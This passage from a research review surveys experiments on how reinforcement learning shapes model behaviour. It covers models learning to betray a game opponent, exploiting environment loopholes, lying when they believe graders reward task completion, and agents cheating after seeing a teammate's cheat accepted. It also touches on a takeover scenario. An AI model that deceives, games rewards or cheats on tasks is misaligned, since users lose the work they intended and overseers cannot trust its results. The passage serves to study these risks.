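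Other experiments changed the reward directly. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans rewarded a model for its winnings in a repeated game against a cooperative opponent. The model learned to betray the opponent and also became more selfish in unrelated tests. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models trained in four environments with loopholes often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. Reinforcement learning can therefore push behaviour in opposite directions, depending on what it rewards.

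A study of OpenAI's o3 suggests that reinforcement learning can also train a model to act on what it believes its graders want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compared an early and a late version from a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. The researchers further trained copies of each version on invented documents. One set described graders who reward finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, and the other set reversed these roles. The late version lied 87% of the time after training on the first set and 9% after training on the second. The researchers see some evidence that this dependence on the graders developed during reinforcement learning.

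Turner was right that a reward signal need not become a system's goal, but in this case the model's beliefs about reward strongly affected its behavior. This makes the first part of Cotra's takeover scenario more plausible, although a model that pursued only a good grade on the current task would behave the same way.

Most of these experiments tested one model at a time, which can miss the effects of interaction between agents. Rajcic and Søgaard propose studying goal-directedness as emerging among many interacting agents. In Vaid's experiments with teams of agents, those that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

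An agent that cheats gets a measured result without doing what the user intended, but it might be repeating a trick it learned in training rather than planning. Developers could look for where the habit came from by testing copies of the model saved throughout training on the same tasks, as Alparslan and colleagues did with OLMo.
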